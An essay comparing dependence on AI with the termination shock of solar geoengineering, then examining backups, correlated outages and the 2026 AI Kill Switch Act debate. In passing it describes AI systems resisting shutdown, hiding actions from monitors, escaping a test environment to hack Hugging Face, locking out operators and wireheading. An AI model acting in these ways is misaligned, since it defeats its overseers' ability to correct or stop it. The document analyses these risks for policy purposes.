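In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), Tang and Kemp suggest that fossil fuel companies and others who profited from solar geoengineering might use it to delay emissions cuts, or even push for more cooling over time. More cooling would make stopping more dangerous, which would strengthen the case for continuing. Similarly, an AI supplier could truthfully cite the danger of an outage as a reason to renew its contract, even if its own sales had created that danger.

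Many experts find the general story plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes a description of overreliance as a silent, self-reinforcing process that is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have absorbed it. This is evidence of what informed people fear, but it doesn't show how far the process has gone or how often it becomes irreversible.

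### Lock-in at the research stage

If stopping keeps getting harder, it is easiest near the beginning. In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* (2018), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that a society could start to become locked in to solar geoengineering even during research, before anyone has decided to cool the planet. She defines lock-in as keeping a technology because of the high cost of abandoning it rather than because of its benefits.

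McKinnon identifies four feedbacks that could cause this. A research programme is expensive to start, so once one has funding it is harder to launch a rival, even a better one. The established programme also improves with experience, which widens its lead. People get used to it, and children who grow up with it have no other standard for what is normal. Finally, each country has more reason to speed up its own programme when others start theirs, as happened with nuclear weapons.

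Solar geoengineering also can't be fully tested without deploying it on the whole planet, so research can turn into deployment without a clear decision. A bank, by contrast, can try a new AI model in one branch and compare the results with those of its other branches. But this trial can't show what would happen if every bank lost the same model on the same day. Nobody can observe that until every bank depends on the model.

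McKinnon adapts her four feedbacks from general work on how technologies become entrenched, so they apply easily to AI. Their generality also makes them weak evidence about any particular system, since similar feedbacks have helped many technologies that people later dropped. She accepts that whether lock-in has begun in geoengineering is an empirical question. She recommends that anyone who promotes geoengineering research also watch for signs of lock-in and be able to restrict or end the programme without much difficulty if those signs appear.

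McKinnon also argues that creating this kind of dependence can be wrong even if nothing bad comes of it. In her most hopeful scenario, people begin geoengineering in 2060, phase it out smoothly from 2160, and have a stable climate by 2300. Later generations would still have a complaint, because their predecessors knowingly exposed them to the risk of a termination shock without providing a way to stop. She compares this to drunk driving, which we condemn even when the driver gets home without hitting anyone. The same complaint could apply to AI if the people who saved money by closing the fallbacks had retired before the system failed.

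### Does "too costly to stop" mean "never stopped"?

Everything so far supports the claim that shutting down AI systems will become disruptive, but it doesn't necessarily follow that people will never do it.

Let *C* be the cost of stopping an AI system, *D* the damage from a disaster that stopping would prevent, and *p* the probability of that disaster if the system keeps running. If decision-makers care only about expected losses, they should stop when

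*p* × *D* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *D*.

Suppose the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and shutting the system down today would do 20. Shutdown is then justified if the chance of disaster is at least 2 percent. If dependence raises the harm from shutdown to 100 units over the next decade, that threshold rises to 10 percent. Over the same decade, the estimated chance of disaster might grow from 1 percent to 8 percent without ever reaching the threshold, so shutdown would never look worthwhile.

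This is the most worrying version of the argument because it doesn't assume cowardice or corruption. It also shows how extreme the conclusion "never" is, since dependence rules out a stop at every level of danger only if the harm from stopping (*C*) is at least as large as the harm from the disaster (*D*). Kaczynski makes this kind of claim when he compares stopping to suicide. It might be true of a fully automated civilisation whose machines nobody understands, but it is much less plausible for a service whose loss would cause a deep recession, if the alternative were a serious risk of human extinction.

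Real decisions will depart from the formula, mostly in ways that favour delay. The harm from stopping is immediate and fairly certain, while the danger of leaving the system on is uncertain and experts will disagree about it. A minister who orders a shutdown will be blamed for the blackouts and will struggle to prove that it prevented a disaster. Governments may therefore wait well past the point at which stopping is the better choice under the formula.

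The formula also compares stopping now with never stopping, which is the wrong comparison if the system will eventually stop anyway. In the example, people who expected the system to fail in ten years would be choosing between a loss of 20 now and a loss of 100 later. Stopping early could then be worthwhile even with no risk of disaster, depending on how much the system would have earned in between. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely something else is to stop the system first.

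### Stops that nobody chooses

In Growiec and Prettner's scenario, an AI stops working without anyone switching it off, so human reluctance to switch it off gives no protection. The AI might modify itself to receive unlimited reward without doing any work, a failure known as wireheading. Or it might calculate that its future holds more bad than good, and shut down. The harm would depend heavily on timing. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI that wireheaded on its first day would do no harm, since nobody would yet depend on it.

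In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) accept that the prospect of rapid warming would give people a strong incentive to keep spraying aerosols for geoengineering, but they describe how a pandemic, nuclear war or other global disaster could destroy the ability to continue. Survivors would then face a termination shock as well. Baum and colleagues include human extinction among the plausible worst cases, but stress that the scenario could happen without claiming that it is likely.

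Baum and colleagues also mention a simpler route to termination: a group that opposed geoengineering on moral grounds might gain control of it and end it deliberately. Severe harm deters only people who expect to suffer it or who think it outweighs everything else.

Tang and Kemp call the general problem latent risk, a danger that lies dormant until another shock activates it. Geoengineering would make the likely climate outcomes milder and the unlikely ones much worse. They consider latent risk the most serious way geoengineering could contribute to a global catastrophe, ahead of direct ecological damage. One triggering shock they describe is a severe solar storm, which could cut off electricity for months and disable the aircraft and satellites that a spraying programme would need.

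The chance of such a shock accumulates over time. Tang and Kemp cite one model that puts the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 percent a year. Phasing out two degrees of cooling at Parker and Irvine's rate takes a century, and if the risk stayed constant the chance of at least one such war in that time would be

1 − 0.991^100 ≈ 0.6, or about 60 percent.

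One model's estimate is weak evidence, and estimates of the chance of an extreme solar storm in roughly the next decade vary even more, from 0.46 percent to 20.3 percent. But even a small annual risk becomes large if people have to avoid the event for a century.

An AI system would be vulnerable to some of the same shocks. A solar storm that brought down the power grid would also bring down the data centres. While the power was off, losing the AI might add little to the damage, because most of the services it ran would have failed anyway. Losing the AI would do more harm if engineers needed it to restore the grid, or if the power returned long before the AI did.

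Parker and Irvine answer this in the climate case by arguing that spraying is so cheap that even a badly damaged world economy could afford to resume it. Tang and Kemp reply that this assumes governments will do what is obviously in their interest, and they offer the COVID-19 pandemic as a counterexample. They cite an estimate that another three billion vaccine doses would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion for a cost of $18 billion to $120 billion. The benefits would have been at least 145 times the cost, yet production stayed far too low.

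This reply is hard to reconcile with the wider argument that people will never switch off a vital AI system. That argument depends on people responding to the huge harm a shutdown would do, while the reply depends on them sometimes ignoring such harm and failing to restart a vital system. If incentives are as unreliable as the vaccine example suggests, a government might also panic or miscalculate and switch off an AI system that it can't do without.

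The two claims are compatible if the underlying cause is inertia. Leaving a system running requires no decision, whereas stopping or restarting it requires many people to agree and act. A dependent society would then be slow to stop a dangerous AI system and also slow to recover when an outside event stopped it. This seems to me the most defensible form of the pessimistic case, and it is weaker than the claim that shutdown becomes impossible.

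Tang and Kemp consider latent risk a concern only when a large amount of cooling is in place and a global calamity keeps it from resuming for several years. They think a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but they doubt that governments would keep it small. Unlike Parker and Irvine, they expect countries to turn to geoengineering in an emergency, when there is already a great deal of warming to mask.

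### The comparison with electricity and farming

A critic could accept all of this and still ask why dependence on AI is a problem. Most people would already starve without farming, because the world's population is far too large to return to hunting and gathering. Yet hardly anyone thinks farming was a mistake. Its benefits are enormous, and it is very unlikely to stop entirely and for good. The same is broadly true of electricity.

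In this view, a society should accept dependence if the yearly benefit exceeds the yearly chance of a lasting loss times the damage that loss would cause. If a system provides 10 units of benefit a year and losing it would do 500 units of damage, dependence is worthwhile if the yearly chance of losing it is below 2 percent. People don't usually make this calculation carefully. The estimates of solar storm risk that Tang and Kemp cite differ by a factor of more than 40, and few people would suggest giving up electricity until scientists narrow the range.

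This is a good reply to anyone who treats dependence as bad in itself, and McKinnon's definition of lock-in helps to explain why. Society keeps electricity mainly because it is useful, so by her definition it isn't locked in to electricity, however painful a blackout would be. She does think society became locked in to fossil fuels, because it had built so much around them that it kept burning them after the harm was clear. Depending on a service is different from being stuck with one harmful way of providing it, and only the second gives people a reason to want to stop.

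The reply therefore works for AI if people are unlikely ever to need to switch it off, and the two sides disagree about how likely that is. Nobody expects to have to shut down all farming because it has become dangerous, and a disease in one crop leaves the others growing. But needing to stop AI is one of the main possibilities that safety researchers are trying to prepare for, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect thousands of services at once. If the chance of needing a lasting stop were 5 percent a year, the system in the example would have an expected loss of 25 units a year against a benefit of 10. At 0.5 percent, the expected loss would be 2.5, and depending on the system would be reasonable.

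## The case that good design prevents the shock

The likelihood of a lasting stop therefore determines whether dependence is a sensible bet. Parker and Irvine tried to assess this likelihood for solar geoengineering. For each event that people had said could end a programme, they traced the steps and asked what else would have to go wrong before temperatures jumped. They concluded that a few fairly simple policies would protect a programme against almost anything short of a global catastrophe.

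Part of their case is about motive. Ken Caldeira, who worked on one of the early termination simulations, said in MIT Technology Review's *Here's the reason we'd never halt a geoengineering project midway through* that if stopping something would be catastrophic, people usually treat that as a reason to carry on. Writers who expect society to become trapped by AI start from the same observation. Parker and Irvine find it reassuring, because a society with a strong motive to keep a system running should be willing to pay to protect it.

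### From a trigger to a shock

Cooling of more than 1 watt per square metre, or very roughly 0.8°C eventually, would take hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields. Attackers could cause a termination shock only if they got past the defences and disabled a large share of this fleet, and nobody repaired or replaced the aircraft for several months. A cyberattack might ground the whole fleet at once, but the operators would still have those months to recover.

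A war or an economic collapse could instead ruin the operators themselves. A shock would follow only if every other country able to spray were disabled too. A disaster in one region couldn't disable them all if they were spread around the world.

A worldwide disaster might leave countries too poor to continue solar geoengineering, so Parker and Irvine calculated how far economic output would have to fall before that happened. In line with the highest estimates at the time, they assumed $50 billion for the hardware and $12.5 billion a year for spraying. If countries had to replace all the hardware in a single year, the combined output of the 20 largest economies would have to fall by about 92 percent, from nearly $62 trillion to $5 trillion, before the programme took more than 1 percent of it. If the aircraft survived and only the running costs remained, output would have to fall by 98 percent.

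China or the United States could lose 70 percent of its output and still run solar geoengineering alone for less than 1 percent of its remaining output. European output fell by 13 percent during the First World War and the Spanish flu, 8 percent in the Great Depression and 21 percent in the Second World War.

So money probably wouldn't be the obstacle. But the calculation is of little use for a world that had actually lost nine tenths of its output, where refineries, airfields and governments might have stopped working even if spraying was cheap. Parker and Irvine accept that a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or an extreme pandemic could end the spraying, and that few policies would help if one did.

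The remaining route is political. Opponents of geoengineering would have to win power at home, prefer a sudden stop to every milder option, such as different particles, different spraying sites or a slow phase-out, and impose the stop on every other country able to spray. Parker and Irvine doubt that many opponents would want a sudden stop. They compare these opponents to people who fought the building of a nuclear power station near their homes but, once it was running, would want it carefully decommissioned rather than melted down.

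When many parties can maintain the cooling, even a government that wanted to end it suddenly couldn't do so by grounding its own aircraft, because others could make up the difference. Parker and Irvine call this a key finding.

### The remedies

Each remedy blocks one of these routes. Operators would spread the spraying over many sites and guard them as they guard power stations or military bases. Someone would keep spare aircraft, which could be based anywhere in the world. Several countries would be able to run the programme, so losing one of them wouldn't stop it.

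The political remedies aim to reduce the number of people who want the cooling programme stopped. Countries would agree on the programme as widely as possible, compensate those it harmed, and help them adapt. They would also increase the cooling slowly and monitor its effects, so that they could detect any serious harm while stopping was still safe. If problems appeared later, they could switch to another method of cooling instead of ending it altogether.

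Parker and Irvine think societies already behave this way when the stakes are high enough. Hospitals have backup generators and countries keep spare power stations. The European Union, China and Russia each built a satellite navigation system even though they could use the American one. In *Governing the Termination Problem in Solar Radiation Management*, Rabitz (2018) examined institutions and was similarly optimistic. He proposed scientific oversight, phase-out mechanisms and benefits limited to participating countries, and concluded that termination raises fewer challenges for international governance than people usually assume.

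They mention counterexamples, including the flood defences that failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear plant's exposure to tsunamis. They also warn that if spraying proved much more expensive or difficult than current estimates suggest, fewer countries could maintain it and the system would be more fragile.

### McKinnon's reply

Pangloss is the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, mostly leaves the physics alone and argues that Parker and Irvine have a Panglossian view of politics. (The "geoclique" is Eli Kintisch's name for the leading geoengineering researchers.)

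She points out that a network of sites in many countries works only if those countries cooperate and trust one another for decades, possibly centuries. Private companies would probably own parts of the network, and they would have to cooperate too. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli and American start-up, has already raised $60 million for outdoor experiments, according to Chalmin in *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, an update from a group that opposes geoengineering.

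Spreading the system across countries might not protect it. To save money, countries might specialise, with drones from China, nozzles from Russia, sulphur compounds from Iran and monitoring from Canada. Each country would then be a single point of failure, so an earthquake in China could stop the whole system.

One safeguard is to duplicate every part of the system somewhere else, but the copies would have to stay compatible with the originals, which takes even more cooperation. McKinnon adds that duplication would at least double the cost. And if a single backup is all that prevents a catastrophe, people may reasonably want a second one.

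Parker and Irvine would prefer one country, or a small group, to keep a complete spare system. McKinnon thinks this could be worse than having no spare. Whoever owned it would hold great power, so rivals would race to build their own. A country with a spare might then sabotage the shared system to take control of the world's temperature. If several countries had spares, they would have reasons to attack one another's. Guarding these systems would mean protecting aircraft, factories and supply chains, with inspectors everyone trusted. Giving that job to one powerful country would be simpler but would concentrate control again.

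McKinnon argues that nobody knows whether any of this would happen, and that it would be wrong to plan on the best case when the possible losses are enormous and would fall on people who had no part in the decision. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which people should take precautions without waiting for an exact probability if the potential loss is massive, they understand how it could come about, and the conditions for it are building up.

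Several scientists and officials had similar doubts when Parker and Irvine's paper came out. McSweeney (2018), in *Solar geoengineering*, quotes Janos Pasztor, who led a geoengineering governance initiative. He agreed that the physical backups might be easy, but expected a global agreement on how to use them to be a "massive undertaking". Anthony Jones, a climate researcher, noted that the paper didn't consider a country going ahead without international consent, which would make early termination more likely.

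More recently, Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, objected that climate modellers typically assume perfect cooperation and uninterrupted spraying. They also described how termination could happen without an attack or any real side effect. Governments respond to what they believe geoengineering is doing, and natural weather varies so much that they could easily blame geoengineering for a drought it didn't cause. A country might then stop spraying, spray more, or try to counteract the spraying.

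### What survives

McKinnon's objection about single points of failure applies to one system whose functions are divided among several countries, not to the several complete systems that Parker and Irvine seem to have in mind. Satellite navigation suggests that countries will build complete duplicates because they don't trust one another. Trust would still matter for deciding how much to spray, but countries could build the spare aircraft without it.

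The objection that a second set of hardware would cost too much is also fairly weak. At $50 billion, the hardware would cost less than 0.1 percent of the figure Parker and Irvine used for world output.

Sabotage is more worrying, though the incentive is probably narrower than McKinnon suggests. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) describes what the economist Martin Weitzman called the "free driver" problem. If spraying is cheap, the country that wants the most cooling can provide it, and everybody else has to live with the result. That country doesn't need to destroy anyone's aircraft because it can add its own. Sabotage makes more sense for a country that wants less cooling, or a different pattern of it, but that country would risk a termination shock on its own territory.

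The finding that nobody can end the cooling alone may also have an exception. Parker and colleagues consider a country that lets the spraying continue but cancels its effect, either by releasing a short-lived greenhouse gas or by making the particles clump together and fall sooner. Suppose country A wants geoengineering, country B would rather counteract it than put up with it, and both would prefer no geoengineering to two programmes that cancel out. If A knows this, it won't start, so B effectively has a veto. The methods are hypothetical, and Parker and colleagues warn that developing them could lead to dangerous brinkmanship instead. B's threat is also most credible before a programme begins, because once the spraying is hiding a lot of warming, cancelling its effect quickly would cause a termination shock that B would suffer too.

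McKinnon's point that countries can afford to do something and still not do it is much harder to answer. Her evidence is their long failure to cut emissions. This is an imperfect guide to whether they would restart a stopped programme, because a country that cuts emissions pays now for benefits that come later and mostly go to others, whereas a country that resumed spraying would soon cool itself. But keeping spare aircraft ready for a century looks a lot like cutting emissions, since countries would have to pay every year for a benefit that may never come, and each could hope that another would pay. Tang and Kemp think it would be relatively straightforward to protect spraying against terrorists and natural disasters, but they note in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* that strong backups rarely exist because of the pressure to cut costs.

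Good design could therefore make an accidental shock unlikely. Parker and Irvine make a persuasive case for which design would do it, but a much weaker one that anyone would keep paying for it. They partly concede this when they say that people won't necessarily build a robust system just because it's possible.

### Backups for AI

Other suppliers' models, older models, simpler software and trained staff could serve as backups for an AI system, as spare aircraft would for geoengineering. Some of these backups need far less political cooperation than McKinnon feared would be needed for geoengineering. For example, a company can sign contracts with three rival AI suppliers without any treaty.

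Having a second supplier helps with ordinary faults. Ookla, a firm that measures internet performance, identified 51 days of serious disruption to AI platforms in early 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of them, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. A Claude customer who could have switched to another model would presumably have avoided much of this disruption. But the same post attributes a significant share of AI downtime to cloud infrastructure, and rival suppliers may rent the same infrastructure.

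On 3 September 2026, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed a little over an hour later. Ticong (2026) compared the companies' records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that the three disruptions overlapped for 93 minutes. Some users of Google's Gemini also reported problems that morning.

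The overlap may have been a coincidence. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". Claude's maker, Anthropic, rents the entire capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* noted that Anthropic had not said whether its own outage was related. ITPro also reported an unconfirmed theory among users that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT.

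Even if neither explanation is true of that morning, both describe ways separate suppliers could fail together. A rush of customers from one failed supplier could overload the others. If three equal suppliers each use 80 percent of their capacity, and one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those needs 120 percent. To survive the loss of one supplier, all three would normally have to run at no more than two thirds of capacity, and to survive the loss of two, at no more than one third. Competing companies have little reason to leave that much expensive hardware idle.

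Shared infrastructure can matter even more. Suppose that each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable at the moment a customer needs it. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three are unavailable is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. Now add a 1 percent chance that something they share, such as a cloud service or a fault in a common type of chip, disables all of them. The total rises to just over 1 percent, about 80 times as high. Adding a fourth supplier that relied on the same service would make almost no difference.

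McKinnon's argument about single points of failure is stronger for AI than for aircraft. Complete, separate spraying fleets are at least easy to imagine, but AI suppliers already share layers of their systems, and a customer may not know which ones.

An older model from the same supplier is an even less independent backup. The September outage affected three Claude models at once, according to Engadget. Related models can also share a flaw, so if the newest one turns out to be unsafe, its predecessor may be too. Trained staff and simpler software that doesn't use a language model avoid this problem, but organizations tend not to keep either when they don't need them.

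Because AI buffers can be so short, a backup also has to be set up in advance. Ticong points out that an application built around one supplier can't switch to another automatically unless engineers have prepared it to. A contract with a second supplier is of little use during an outage if nobody has connected that supplier's model.

An organisation could also adapt Parker and Irvine's slow ramp-up by handing over work in stages and checking at each stage that it could still manage without the AI. It would then notice its own growing dependence, but not that hundreds of other organisations had chosen the same backup.

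### Harder to lose, harder to stop

Parker and Irvine call their own finding a "double-edged sword". If no country can end geoengineering alone, people who suffer badly from its side effects may be unable to end it. This could happen to a minority or conceivably even a majority, especially if they are poor and have little political power.

Having several AI suppliers makes it easier to switch off one supplier's faulty model, because the others can take over, but it doesn't help if all AI has to stop. Suppose the organisation that handles 100 units of work a week, 60 of them with AI, divides the AI work equally between three suppliers. If one stops, the organisation loses 20 units and still handles 80, which is just enough to avoid failure, even without any reserve. If all three stop, it loses all 60 and, with its decayed reserve, needs 17.5 weeks to recover, the same as with a single supplier.

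Having several AI suppliers may well make termination shock worse over time. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm without competitors has less reason to preserve its workers' skills as AI becomes more reliable. Three suppliers are more reliable than one, so a firm that feels safe with three may let its reserve of skilled workers decline. The service would then have fewer outages, but a stop affecting all three suppliers would do more harm.

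A general stop also becomes harder to carry out. Everyone who could provide the service has to stop, and anyone who refuses can take over the others' customers. Suppose each supplier has a 90 percent chance of obeying a stop order and, again, a 5 percent chance of being unavailable by accident.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that all are unavailable by accident | Chance that all obey a stop order |
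|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 73% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 35% |

The numbers are invented, and both columns treat the suppliers as independent. The figures in the last column would be higher if the suppliers were in one country and all obeyed the same government, and lower if they were in rival countries and each refused to stop until the others had. A model that anyone can download and run has no fixed list of suppliers.

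The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 shows the trade-off on a small scale. If other public models were comparable, as Anthropic argued, customers could switch to them fairly easily, but the order also did little to make those capabilities unavailable.

If ten AI suppliers all depended on one cloud company, an accident there could disable them all, but a government could also stop all ten with a single order. Moving each supplier to its own data centres would remove both the shared weakness and the ability to stop them all at once. People who worry mainly about outages should therefore want suppliers to be as independent as possible, while people who worry mainly about dangerous AI may prefer to keep a few places from which someone could stop them all.

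Trained staff and simpler software largely avoid this conflict. They can keep an essential service going after an accident, and also after a deliberate stop, because an order to switch off AI doesn't apply to them. Most organisations would choose another AI supplier as their backup if nobody asked them to prepare for a general stop, because it is usually cheaper and more convenient.

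## The dispute over mandatory AI shutdown powers

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to keep a working emergency stop and would let the government order them to use it. Supporters think people can't claim to control an AI system unless someone can always switch it off. Critics answer that using the emergency stop could bring down the infrastructure it was meant to protect. Both positions depend on which systems officials could stop and what would happen to the people relying on those systems.

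### What the bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers it to others online, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. It would exempt companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

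The law would therefore not at first cover a new company with a very capable model and little revenue. It would probably also not cover a company that only published its model for others to download, unless the Secretary widened the definition.

Covered companies would need the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others have no minimum harm, so the Secretary could act on them before a disaster. They include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI concealing its actions from a monitoring system, and an AI pursuing a goal that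 its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which may rule out the sponsors' main example. In that incident, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the model got out, but the text is unclear on this.

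The sponsors' other example, the June 2026 order against Anthropic, also matches the bill poorly. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The report raised the prospect of people misusing the model, whereas most of the bill's triggers concern an AI acting against its developer's wishes.

A company that failed to maintain a switch would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days at the higher rate. But a company with AI revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine could cost it less than obeying. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which might matter more to a company of that size.

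### What would happen to dependent services

The bill gives dependent services little protection. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated approach, which could include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill does not require suppliers or their customers to have a backup ready.

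The protection is weaker still once there is an emergency. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill does not explicitly require weighing the harm that stopping would cause. The company must, as far as practicable, tell users about the order and its likely effects, but users have no right to advance notice. The bill also sets no maximum length for an order and no test for lifting one, even though a stop causes a termination shock only if it lasts for some time.

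A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force during that time, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not reply. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill would give no right of appeal to a hospital that used the model, and a service that can tolerate only a few hours of disruption would fail long before the Secretary's deadline.

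The graduated options could make a large difference if officials used them. In the earlier example, the organisation with the decayed reserve could lose 25 of its 60 units of AI work at once without failing. Cutting the model's capacity by 40 percent would remove 24 units, so the service would survive, whereas a full shutdown would leave it with too little capacity. Slowing a dangerous model may not be enough to contain it, but it could allow time to find other ways of doing the work.

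TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the question of continuity for businesses within days of the bill's introduction.

### Progress and rival proposals

The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that in late November Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session. That session runs between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress starts, it lapses and its sponsors will have to start again.

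On 24 September the Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would also require developers to install a kill switch, according to his announcement on Targeted News Service. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) also mentions a Senate bill and an executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September to advance the creation of a switch.

The FRONTIER Act, an earlier House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, mostly covers the period before a model's public release. It would require risk-management plans and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on Lieu's official website. Such a law could help identify a dangerous model before anyone relied on it, when stopping it would be least disruptive. It would help less with a model that turned out to be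 dangerous after several years of use.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The remark in the title suggests one reason, which is that a British switch would not stop an American system.

American shutdown powers can still affect Britain. The June order cut off British users without warning, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*. The US government chose the shutdown, but it would have felt like a forced termination to a British company that relied on the models, because neither the company nor the British government had any say.

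### The case for a guaranteed stop

No US law requires the developers of the most powerful models to be able to intervene if a system behaves dangerously, as Lieu's office argued in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu thinks this gap matters more now that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll does not show whether voters would still support it if a shutdown disrupted their own bank or hospital.

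The sponsors also point out that the government has already shut down commercial AI models, using an export law that Lieu's office calls an awkward tool for the job. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made a similar criticism soon after the June order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports his argument that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security but no coherent rules for when to use it. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, as long as outside experts assess them and the law guards against political favouritism.

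Seen this way, the bill would put rules on a power that already exists. It requires stated grounds, an audit, a report to Congress and a chance to appeal, which is a clear improvement on an unexplained letter. But the bill doesn't limit the export law, so a government that found the new rules inconvenient could go back to using that law instead.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the bill for a commercial reason. He compares a kill switch to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and expects companies that can shut down their AI agents to win customers and enter "higher-stakes markets." He may well be right, but wider adoption would also make the switch more dangerous to use. If hospitals and banks adopt AI because they know it can be shut down, more of them will depend on it when a shutdown happens.

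### The objection that the switch is the danger

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen criticized the bill within a week of its introduction, in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air and locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. They argue that a kill switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. They prefer rules that focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

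The case of the locked-out operators is a good argument against a shutdown method that works only through the AI's own servers, but a weaker one against methods that don't depend on those servers, such as disconnecting a data centre's network cables.

The claim that shutdown powers create new risks is more troubling. A hacker or a hostile state might trigger the switch, as Hendrycks and colleagues feared for power grids. Officials might act on a false alarm. Even a justified order would harm services that had no replacement for the model.

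Whether these dangers outweigh the benefits depends on how much society relies on the AI. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 percent chance of a real emergency, which would do 1,000 units of harm unless someone used the switch, and a 4 percent chance that officials use it by mistake. If a shutdown does 100 units of harm, the switch saves 900 units in a real emergency, so its expected yearly benefit is

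0.02 × 900 − 0.04 × 100 = 14 units.

If growing dependence raises the harm from a shutdown to 400 units, the result is

0.02 × 600 − 0.04 × 400 = −4 units.

The switch has gone from useful to harmful, even though the AI is just as dangerous as before and officials are no more careless. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the switch always works in a real emergency, but they suggest that the sponsors could be right about today's models and Bambauer and Nguyen right about models ten years from now. Better backups or fewer false alarms would make the switch useful again.

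The op-ed's title goes further and predicts that a switch will cause doomsday. The June withdrawal caused nothing like that, but it was an easy test because hardly anyone had come to depend on the two models.

### Who decides, and what stops

In October, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) asked who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The summary under the headline of their article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, describes the current answers as "dangerously unclear."

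Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide on shutdowns, acting through CISA, whose job includes protecting critical infrastructure. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Regulators of hospitals and banks would have no formal role, although they are more likely to know how long those services could cope.

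The scope of a shutdown order is harder to define, because one model can support thousands of unrelated services. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an intervention can range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data centre. Officials would need to know the source of the incident, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controlled that measure. Suspending one customer's account would be much safer for everyone else than withdrawing the model, but only if that customer was causing the incident.

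Even a clear decision might be difficult to enforce. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and legally. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. The paper also criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to carry out the decision.

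They set out a series of escalating responses, with different people in control at each step. The side effects in the last column below are inferences from what each step would disconnect, not their findings.

| Action | Who could take it | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the AI voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Services using the same accounts stop |
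| Shut down the model | Developer | Every customer of that model loses it |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | Other customers in the building lose their systems |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Unrelated traffic on the same links stops |
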